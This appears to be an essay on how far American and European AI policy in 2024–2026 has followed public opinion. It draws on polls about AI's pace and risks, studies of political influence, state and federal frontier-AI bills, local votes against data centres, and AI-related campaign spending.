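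Foreigners, children and future people cannot vote in a country's elections. That is a reason to extend democratic control beyond one country's current voters and to limit what those voters may do to everyone else, but not a reason to leave the decisions to AI companies.

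## What the public wants from AI and how firmly

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, using a panel it recruits by random sampling. Labow reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 8 percent said too slowly, and roughly a quarter said the pace was about right. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

Other pollsters got similar results with different answer options. In a February survey by Pew Research Center, 63 percent said AI was advancing "too quickly", even though 16 percent said they were not sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In a May survey by YouGov (2026), the figure was 71 percent.

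Americans are also pessimistic about where AI is heading. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), more adults expected AI to have a negative than a positive effect, both on themselves and on society. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and finds the same pattern in each. In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35 percent were very or somewhat excited, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Because those figures add up to 115 percent, at least 15 percent of respondents must have been both concerned and excited.

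Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

### Where the parties differ

In an AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI is developing too fast. Similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritise American workers, innovation and human control of AI. The parties differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries.

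The partisan gap over AI's pace may be recent. In a late May YouGov poll, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In September the heads of the major AI companies called for slower development, and Trump responded by denouncing a "conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). Some Republicans may have followed him. The two pollsters also use different methods, so the change could be smaller than it looks.

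Trump's most loyal supporters tend to agree with him about AI companies but not about data centres. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes an October CNBC poll in which nearly 55 percent of supporters of his MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27 percent preferred a pause. But 40 percent of them would oppose a data centre within 10 miles of their home, and 29 percent would support one. Among all voters, 63 percent did not want one nearby and 13 percent did.

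In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

### How wording changes the answer

Poll results on human extinction vary widely with the question. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* asked about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41 percent were concerned that one would end the human race. The magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters in May and June whether AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 27 percent thought it was (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't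 care*).

These answers are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent can be very concerned about it, and call it a moderate risk, without thinking it likely. But saying that 73 percent of Americans expect AI to kill them misuses the poll.

Support for competing with China varies just as much. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69 percent agreed that staying ahead of China is important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half of AP-NORC's respondents called competition with China extremely or very important. When Fox News made voters choose, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach that manages risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Officials can learn most from the forced choice, because legislatures face the same one. But "careful"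 is an attractive word, and the question did not say how much of its lead the country might lose.

Mentioning a cost can change opinion quickly. In a Politico poll covered by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent supported a new data centre in their area and 28 percent opposed it. Support dropped to 23 percent if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50.

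Other polls show much more opposition even when the question mentions no cost. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May they opposed a data centre in their own community, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports. By then many people may have assumed that a data centre would raise their bills.

### A common opinion that decides few votes

An opinion can be widespread but weak. Millions of people may share a view that they formed only when a pollster called, would drop if it cost them money, or would never use to choose a candidate.

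In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. Jain adds that 25 percent of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, the rate was about one in eighteen (4 of the remaining 73 percent). Voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were therefore hardly any more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading political issue.

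The claim in the article's title that these voters "don't care" goes too far. They may think the danger is decades away, or that no candidate would do anything about it. Some may have given a pollster a dramatic answer they do not really believe. In each case, their opinion would be a poor guide to how they vote, but a credible candidate with a plan might win over those who feel powerless.

Polls disagree about how much AI mattered to voters in the November midterms. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also cites a majority, from NBC's exit polls. But the Republican polling firm Cygnal found AI at the bottom of its list of what drove people's votes (Mills, 2026,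 *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites two more polls from October.

| Poll | What voters could choose | Share choosing AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue for their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote, from a list | 1% |
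| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| The Argument, May–June | Two top issues | 6% |
| Exit poll, November | Any number of crucial or major factors | 56% |

Reminding people that AI is an issue seems to make only a small difference, since AI scored 1 percent even on Cygnal's list. Its score jumps when voters can name as many issues as they like. If an exit poll asked about ten issues and each was a major factor for half of voters, the average voter would have five major factors. Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than AI. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters in a separate survey called government corruption "crucial". The 56 percent for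 AI includes people who called it only a major factor.

None of these questions measures how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, but the issue was not strong enough to overcome party loyalty, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

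That supports the judgement in Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Reason replies that voters dislike data centres mainly because they may raise electricity prices, so some anger about AI will appear in polls as anger about the cost of living. This is plausible, but those voters were responding to their bills. A politician could satisfy them by making data centres pay for their own power, without changing how companies train or test models.

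A small group of voters can still matter in a close race. Hashim and colleagues quote Brad Carson, who leads a network of political committees that support AI safety, on the importance of "stitching together intense voters". If 10 of every 1,000 voters switched from one candidate to the other because of AI, the margin would change by two percentage points. Gun safety and abortion have influenced elections this way without being top-five issues for most voters. AI has no comparable record yet, although it ranked above crime and gun policy in the New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states.

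### Caution in general, and rules in particular

People could agree that AI needs care without agreeing on any specific rules. The best evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They first asked people to rate their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. Average support was well above the midpoint in all seven countries, and among the highest in the United States.

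They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that combine several features. Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. The researchers compared how often people chose proposals with each feature to estimate that feature's separate effect.

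People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. That figure includes pairs in which both proposals had the same objective, so the gap would be larger when safety competed directly with innovation. If the experiment assigned the two objectives independently and equally often, safety won about 62 percent of those direct contests. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong. By the same calculation, government and international rules would each win about 53 percent of their direct contests.

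These figures are much less lopsided than Quinnipiac's result, in which 86 percent of respondents would require companies to meet safety standards. This is partly because people in the experiment had to consider several features at once, and careless answers push every result towards 50 percent. But safety is also easy to endorse when nobody mentions an alternative. The experiment left out other trade-offs, such as higher prices or fewer jobs, so it does not show how much people would give up for safety.

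The preference for safety did not depend on whether people were on the left or the right. It was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, modest in India and too small in China to distinguish from chance. Views on who should be in charge varied more:

- Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese people preferred governments to companies. Brazilians leaned slightly towards companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.
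- Five countries preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference.
- For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between government and company control, though they wanted governments in charge of its use in policing and warfare.

Even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint. Most people would apparently accept a range of regulatory designs, which gives legislators room to compromise. It also means that lobbyists may not provoke much anger if they get a public regulator replaced with an industry body.

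Fox News found that American voters were also vague about who should regulate AI. A majority favored caution, but no regulator had majority support. Asked to choose, 28 percent picked the technology industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president.

The public distinguishes fairly clearly between restricting AI and stopping it. In Quinnipiac's poll, nearly three times as many respondents supported mandatory safety standards, even if they slowed development, as supported a halt.

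### How far experts and the public disagree

Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI rose with education, income, and knowledge of AI. This is evidence against the idea that the public wants rules only because it misunderstands the technology.

Social position affects which rules people want. Well-educated, well-paid managers and professionals favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other people did. They also preferred government control to company control more strongly. These people are not AI experts, but they resemble the officials and advisers who write policy, so legislation could be less cautious than the public would like even without lobbying.

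The comparison by Moreira and colleagues suggests that prominent figures in AI disagree with the public more about AI's benefits than about the need for rules. The heads of AI companies have since also moved closer to the public's view on the speed of AI development. In one poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60 percent of the electorate thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers".

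### Jobs and bills, or a model's values

Most of what people tell pollsters about AI concerns its effects on their lives. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56 percent said it hurts American job creation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In Quinnipiac University's March poll, seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs. When the Politico poll on data centres asked about people's biggest concern, 29 percent chose higher electricity costs, 24 percent blackouts and 21 percent job losses. Parents' worries about AI are harder to measure. In YouGov's survey, 79 percent were concerned about children's development, but the question was about technology in general, which would include social media and phones.

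The main exception is the wish to keep AI under human control, which does concern how AI systems behave. AP-NORC's respondents considered this about as important as protecting workers. But "human control" could mean an off switch, a human who approves each decision, or a company that obeys the law.

Few surveys ask what values a model should follow. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, did so with 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States. They measured support for four reasons to adjust an AI system's answers:

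- **Accuracy and reliability:** the system should give correct answers and not invent facts.
- **Safety:** it should withhold dangerous material, such as instructions for building weapons, and respect rights such as privacy.
- **Bias mitigation:** it should correct stereotypes and other distortions that it picked up from its training data.
- **Aspirational imaginaries:** it should portray society as it ought to be, even where accurate data show something else.

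Accuracy and safety had the strongest support in both the United States and Germany. Support was lower for reducing bias and for aspirational portrayals, especially in Germany, and Americans supported all four more than Germans did. Political ideology mattered more for support of aspirational portrayals in the United States than in Germany, which fits Gabriel's expectation that people with different moral beliefs can agree more easily on avoiding unsafe outcomes than on an ideal society.

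Even the two popular goals can conflict. Accurate instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous, and strong support for both goals does not show where a developer should draw the line. The survey also predates most of the political campaigning about AI, which may have divided Americans further since.

Opposition to nearby data centres is the firmest of these preferences. It appears in polls with different wordings, most Republicans share it, and it grows when people expect higher bills. Voters also acted on it in nearly all of the 41 local measures in November. It can inform decisions about where companies build and who pays for the electricity, but not how companies should train their models.

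Public demand for independent safety checks is firm enough to justify a law, because it is very broad and holds even if the checks would slow development. It is not firm enough to settle who the regulator should be or which tests to use, and an official who ignored it in 2026 would have lost few votes. Just as many people want to protect workers, but this wish is less specific, since it could mean retraining, a tax on automation or a ban on some uses of AI. On the values of the models themselves, the public has given developers a mandate to make their systems accurate and safe, but much less direction on what counts as fair.

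## Whether AI policy has followed public opinion

Popular proposals often fail in Washington, whatever their subject. Between 1981 and 2002, when four in five Americans favoured a change in federal policy, it happened only about 43 percent of the time, and when a narrow majority favoured one, it happened about 30 percent of the time. Given these figures, Congress's record on AI looks less unusual than it would if Congress always did what most people wanted.

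### Whose wishes federal policy follows

The figures come from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the best-known attempt to measure who influences American policy. Gilens and Page took 1,779 cases in which a national survey had asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change, and checked whether the government made that change within four years.

For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support at two income levels. They used people with the median income to represent the average citizen and people at the 90th percentile, whose household income was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, to represent the economic elite. The second group was comfortable rather than rich, but Gilens and Page found that its views were closer to those of the truly wealthy than the average citizen's were.

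They also recorded where powerful interest groups stood, and combined the positions into an index:

ln(strong supporters + ½ × mild supporters + 1) − ln(strong opponents + ½ × mild opponents + 1)

The natural logarithm, ln, gives each extra group on the same side less weight than the one before. If four groups strongly favour an AI testing law and two mildly oppose it, the index is ln 5 minus ln 2, or about 0.92. A fifth strong supporter would raise it by 0.18.

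Gilens and Page then used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Each coefficient below estimates how much the chance of adoption rises, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a factor goes from its lowest to its highest value.

| Whose position | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
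| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem influential until the calculation includes affluent people and interest groups, when their effect almost disappears. If those two groups were neutral, a change had about a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens wanted it. The chance was 18 percent if one in five affluent people favoured a change and 45 percent if four in five did. Replacing five strongly opposed interest groups with five strongly supportive ones raised the chance from 16 to 47 percent.

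Average citizens still got the policies they wanted fairly often, because they usually wanted the same things as the affluent. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". They also found that business groups together had nearly twice the effect of mass-membership groups such as unions, mainly because about twice as many business groups took part in each dispute. Individual groups of either kind had about the same influence.

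### Why the result is disputed

Average and affluent citizens often want the same policies, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error, the two groups' preferences had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match.

In 2015 a researcher at Princeton tested how much this matters by simulating data in which average citizens did have influence. When their true coefficient was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still estimated it at practically zero in over a fifth of the trials. The model also explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so most of what determines a proposal's outcome is not in the model.

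The reanalysis also examined the 185 cases in which majorities of average and affluent citizens took opposite sides. Average citizens got the outcome they wanted in 47 percent of them. However, they more often favoured keeping policy as it was, and only about a third of all the proposed changes went through, so they should have won more than half the time if the tendency for policy to stay the same had been the only factor. The affluent therefore seem to have had some advantage, though a much smaller one than coefficients of 0.76 and 0.03 suggest.

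Gilens and Page defended their conclusion against critics in 2016, arguing that people who get their way only when richer people agree with them have little power of their own. Gilens's earlier book, *Affluence and Influence* (2012), had found that policy followed the affluent on questions where their support differed from that of less affluent people by more than ten percentage points. Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard later reviewed the wider research in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* and found that estimates of political inequality vary considerably depending on how researchers build their models. The affluent probably have more influence than average citizens, but the claim that average citizens have none is much less certain.

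For AI, the dispute over income may matter less than the finding about interest groups. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI rises with income, so a legislature that listened only to the affluent would still have reason to regulate. Organised opposition is a more likely obstacle. Gilens and Page's data may also understate how much that opposition matters, because they cover only questions that pollsters thought worth asking, and few pollsters ask how much computing power should bring a model under a safety law.

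### From California's veto to three state laws

The first major American fight over frontier AI legislation took place in California. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue over severe harms.

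Polls of Californians commissioned by the bill's supporters found large majorities in favour of it. A poll commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, which described the bill as creating a new state agency, found more opposition than support. Both results fit the broader evidence that Americans favour AI safety but have weaker views about who should enforce it.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress. Wiener accepted amendments that removed the proposed agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses passed the bill easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, and so could give the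 public false confidence while leaving out smaller models that were just as dangerous.

Newsom's reason was fair, since cheap models can also do harm. But he could have asked for a broader bill, and the one he signed a year later, SB 53, also focused on the largest developers. It mainly requires them to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener had dropped the shutdown requirement, and legislators removed a plan for independent audits before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but some technology trade groups still opposed it.

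New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors objected. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act close to California's law, and signed it in December. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

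Hochul's changes removed a ban on releasing dangerous models. The public appears to want such a limit, since most of Verasight's respondents would let the federal government block a risky release. The law still gives New Yorkers more information about dangerous models, which moves policy in the direction most people favoured, and it was enacted despite objections from companies that opposed any state law.

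*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds the same pattern across the states up to June 2026. The most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. A law that copies existing practice is easier to pass because fewer companies have reason to fight it, but it is also less likely to change how they train or test models.

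Illinois went somewhat further with SB 315, which its legislature passed in the spring of 2026 and Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. The law requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, a requirement California's legislators had dropped a year earlier. This is closer to the outside review before deployment that Verasight's respondents supported, but an annual audit could come months after a company released a dangerous model.

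### Congress and the attempt to stop the states

While states were passing these laws, opponents of the laws tried to get Congress to block them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. Many technology companies wanted one national standard. State attorneys general and governors of both parties opposed the ban, as did groups concerned about children's safety. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

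Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, some Republicans wanted a compromise that would let states keep laws to protect children and prevent fraud. The leaders dropped the block from the bill in December.

Both defeats seem to have matched public opinion, since preemption did poorly in the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll. But they are weaker evidence of public influence than the lopsided Senate vote suggests. Opponents of preemption only had to keep the law as it was, and Gilens and Page found that majorities usually get their way when they want no change. State officials also had their own powers to defend. They are organised, know how Congress works and can act on a budget bill even when voters aren't following it.

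Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts.

Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* explains that the framework the White House proposed to Congress would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, on the grounds that this is an interstate matter with consequences for national security. States could still enforce general laws on fraud and consumer protection, and keep their zoning powers over AI infrastructure. Voters could therefore still use state and local government to keep a data centre out of their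 town, but not to require safety tests of the models trained there.

### The federal bills of 2026

A more serious attempt at a national safety law came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill would preempt state laws on AI development for three years and replace them with federal duties.

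Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, whereas New York limits the penalty for a first violation to $1 million in total. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that auditors would examine the leading companies twice a year.

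The public had asked for much of this, but the draft would also reduce state power. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also says the language could override all three laws.

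The draft would have weakened other state rules more. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. The draft would have replaced the training-data rule with reporting by frontier developers only, and the watermarking rule with voluntary standards.

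Safety groups were among the draft's opponents. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said it should not pass as written, and recommended narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

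Their objection is reasonable if Congress would otherwise leave the states alone, because states can raise their standards as AI changes. It is weaker if the alternative is preemption with no federal duties. The White House was asking for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft went considerably further than the voluntary reviews Trump had ordered for new models days earlier.

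On July 23, Obernolte introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan again as a sponsor. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the earlier draft. It kept the independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, so the dispute over preemption remained unresolved.

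Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House science committee approved Obernolte's proposal to put the federal AI standards office into law. If enacted, the proposal would prevent a future president from abolishing the office by order. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 17, but none had reached the House floor.

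St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported on September 15 that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. The next day, however, the House passed a bill on data centres and electricity costs. It would require state utility regulators to consider, though not to adopt, a standard for charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need.

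At the end of September, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with technology executives. Companies fared better under it than they would have under the FRONTIER Act, because they could promise to do much of what the bill would have required without facing its penalties. The Accord may still have practical effects, but it is a poor example of a legislature carrying out the public's wishes.

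Congress had not passed a safety law by the autumn of 2026, but it is too early to conclude that AI companies have permanently blocked what the public wants. Gilens and Page's test allows four years for a proposal to be adopted, so one that people supported in mid-2026 would have until mid-2030. Even with 80 percent support, an ordinary proposal would be more likely to fail than to pass within four years. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the odds, but Trump could veto what they pass.

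### Forty votes against data centres

Voters got their way much faster on data centres. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40. Twenty-one were in Ohio. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that four Ohio communities banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, and at least five others banned them altogether. One Wisconsin community will now require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

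The industry's only success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

Meta plans a $1 billion data centre in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people. It could use up to 1.4 gigawatts, 56 times the limit in the four communities with partial bans. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Piqua residents approved a ban and also voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project.

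The score of 40 to 1 exaggerates both the industry's unpopularity and its losses. Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so these communities do not represent the whole country. Several of the votes in Illinois and one in New Jersey were only advisory. Still, opposition extends well beyond these places. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

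Politicians had begun to respond before the vote. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, told the state's environmental regulator on September 21 to stop issuing data centre permits. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had blamed him for the speed of construction and promised a moratorium. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, adds that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which could cost a projected $3.3 billion. The statewide candidates also ran on many other issues, so their victories are weaker evidence of voters' views on data centres than the results of the local measures.

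The voters were mostly concerned about the data centres themselves. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI's expansion. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises anger over utility bills and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. Hinojosa's proposed moratorium would last until Texas passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, which would not prevent a company from training a model that deceives its users.

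The clearest effect of a local ban is on where data centres are built. If Piqua keeps Meta out, the company can look for another site, and Piqua's residents will use the same models as everyone else. Enough bans could also slow AI development, because training and running models takes enormous computing power. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of the country's planned capacity. If a quarter of that capacity were never built, the country would lose about 11 percent of its planned total. Companies could make up some of the loss by building in other states or abroad.

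Slower construction might give legislators more time to write safety rules, which people worried about the speed of AI research want, but it would not make legislators use that time. A shortage of computing power could also lead a developer to use less of it on safety tests, because computing time used for tests is unavailable for training or serving paying customers.

Votes on data centres could steer AI's values only if officials used permission to build as a bargaining tool. For example, a state might offer faster permits to companies that let outside assessors test their models before release. None of the measures Trapnell describes did anything like this, and a town of 20,000 would have trouble judging whether a developer had kept such a promise.

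### Europe passed its law first, then delayed part of it

The European Union adopted a comprehensive AI law in 2024, before any American state had a law on frontier AI safety. Negotiators fought hardest over general-purpose models. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted developers of these models to follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect European companies such as France's Mistral. The European Parliament insisted on legal duties, and the final AI Act included them, with stricter ones for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46.

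In that case, elected representatives overruled a powerful industry and three large governments, though lobbyists obtained exemptions for open-source models. The outcome was also broadly in line with public opinion. In Lundgren and Tallberg's later experiment, Germans were among those who most strongly preferred safety to innovation.

After the act passed, dozens of large European companies, including Mistral and the aircraft maker Airbus, asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, which were due to apply from August 2026. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member governments provisionally agreed to move the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already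 have their own safety rules.

The duties on general-purpose models kept their original date of August 2025. Olson's theory would suggest the opposite, because the few companies that train the largest models should find it easiest to organise. But the high-risk rules affect thousands of ordinary firms that use AI, and politicians find it harder to refuse those firms than a handful of mostly American developers.

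### Testing the theory of quiet politics

Culpepper predicts that business loses when voters pay attention and wins when they don't. The table applies this prediction to the American and European decisions. The table's ratings of public attention are rough judgements, because pollsters rarely measure how many people have heard of a particular bill.

| Decision | Public attention | What happened | Fit with the prediction |
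|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre measures, 2026 | High | Industry lost 40 of 41 | Good |
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | Low outside the technology industry | Most large developers got their way | Good |
| Bans on state AI laws, 2025 | Moderate | Congress dropped them twice | Partial |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | Low | Passed without their strictest provisions | Partial |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Low | Passed with mandatory audits | Poor |
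| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Low | No House vote by mid-September | Good |
| EU high-risk rules, 2025–26 | Low | Negotiators agreed to a delay | Good |

The prediction is fairly accurate, but some of its successes have other explanations. Most bills of any kind never reach the House floor, so the FRONTIER Act's delay would not be surprising even if no company had opposed it. Local ballot measures also avoid the committees, second chambers and vetoes that can stop a bill. If voters could have voted directly on mandatory safety tests, they might have approved them by a wide margin despite paying the subject little attention.

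The fairest comparison comes from one week in September 2026, when the House passed a bill on data centres' electricity costs but left the AI safety bills pending. Both subjects had majority support in polls, but voters were much angrier about electricity, and this greater salience is a good explanation for why the House acted on it sooner. Even so, the bill placed only a mild requirement on utility regulators, so public attention was enough to produce a vote but not a strict rule.

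Illinois is the hardest case for the theory to explain. Few people outside the state's politics had heard of SB 315, yet legislators imposed audits that developers had avoided in California. Divisions within the industry may have helped, as Anthropic's support had helped SB 53. Organised safety groups can also partly substitute for an attentive public by following a bill's text and telling legislators when someone weakens it. Their influence depends on how their money and access compare with those of the companies opposing them.

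## What campaign money and lobbying have bought

Supporters of AI safety rules outspent their opponents in the 2026 congressional elections. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $44.4 million from super PACs that wanted stronger rules and $27.9 million from those that wanted lighter ones. People and companies in the AI industry supplied much of the money on both sides, so the prediction that industry will decide AI policy could still be right.

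### Who paid, and what they wanted

Leading the Future is the largest network on the industry side. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, and wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Gage lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

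Meta has concentrated on the states, which have passed most of the binding AI rules. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Meta funded super PACs in Texas and California, and that Meta and Google backed another for California's legislative races. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state politics that year.

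Public First formed a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. It wants binding safety rules for frontier developers, and also has a super PAC for each party. By Gage's count, Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money.

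Two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, object mainly to the power of the companies that control AI. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI workers and from unions of teachers and professors, and says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". Veterans of Democratic politics lead Tomorrow Together.

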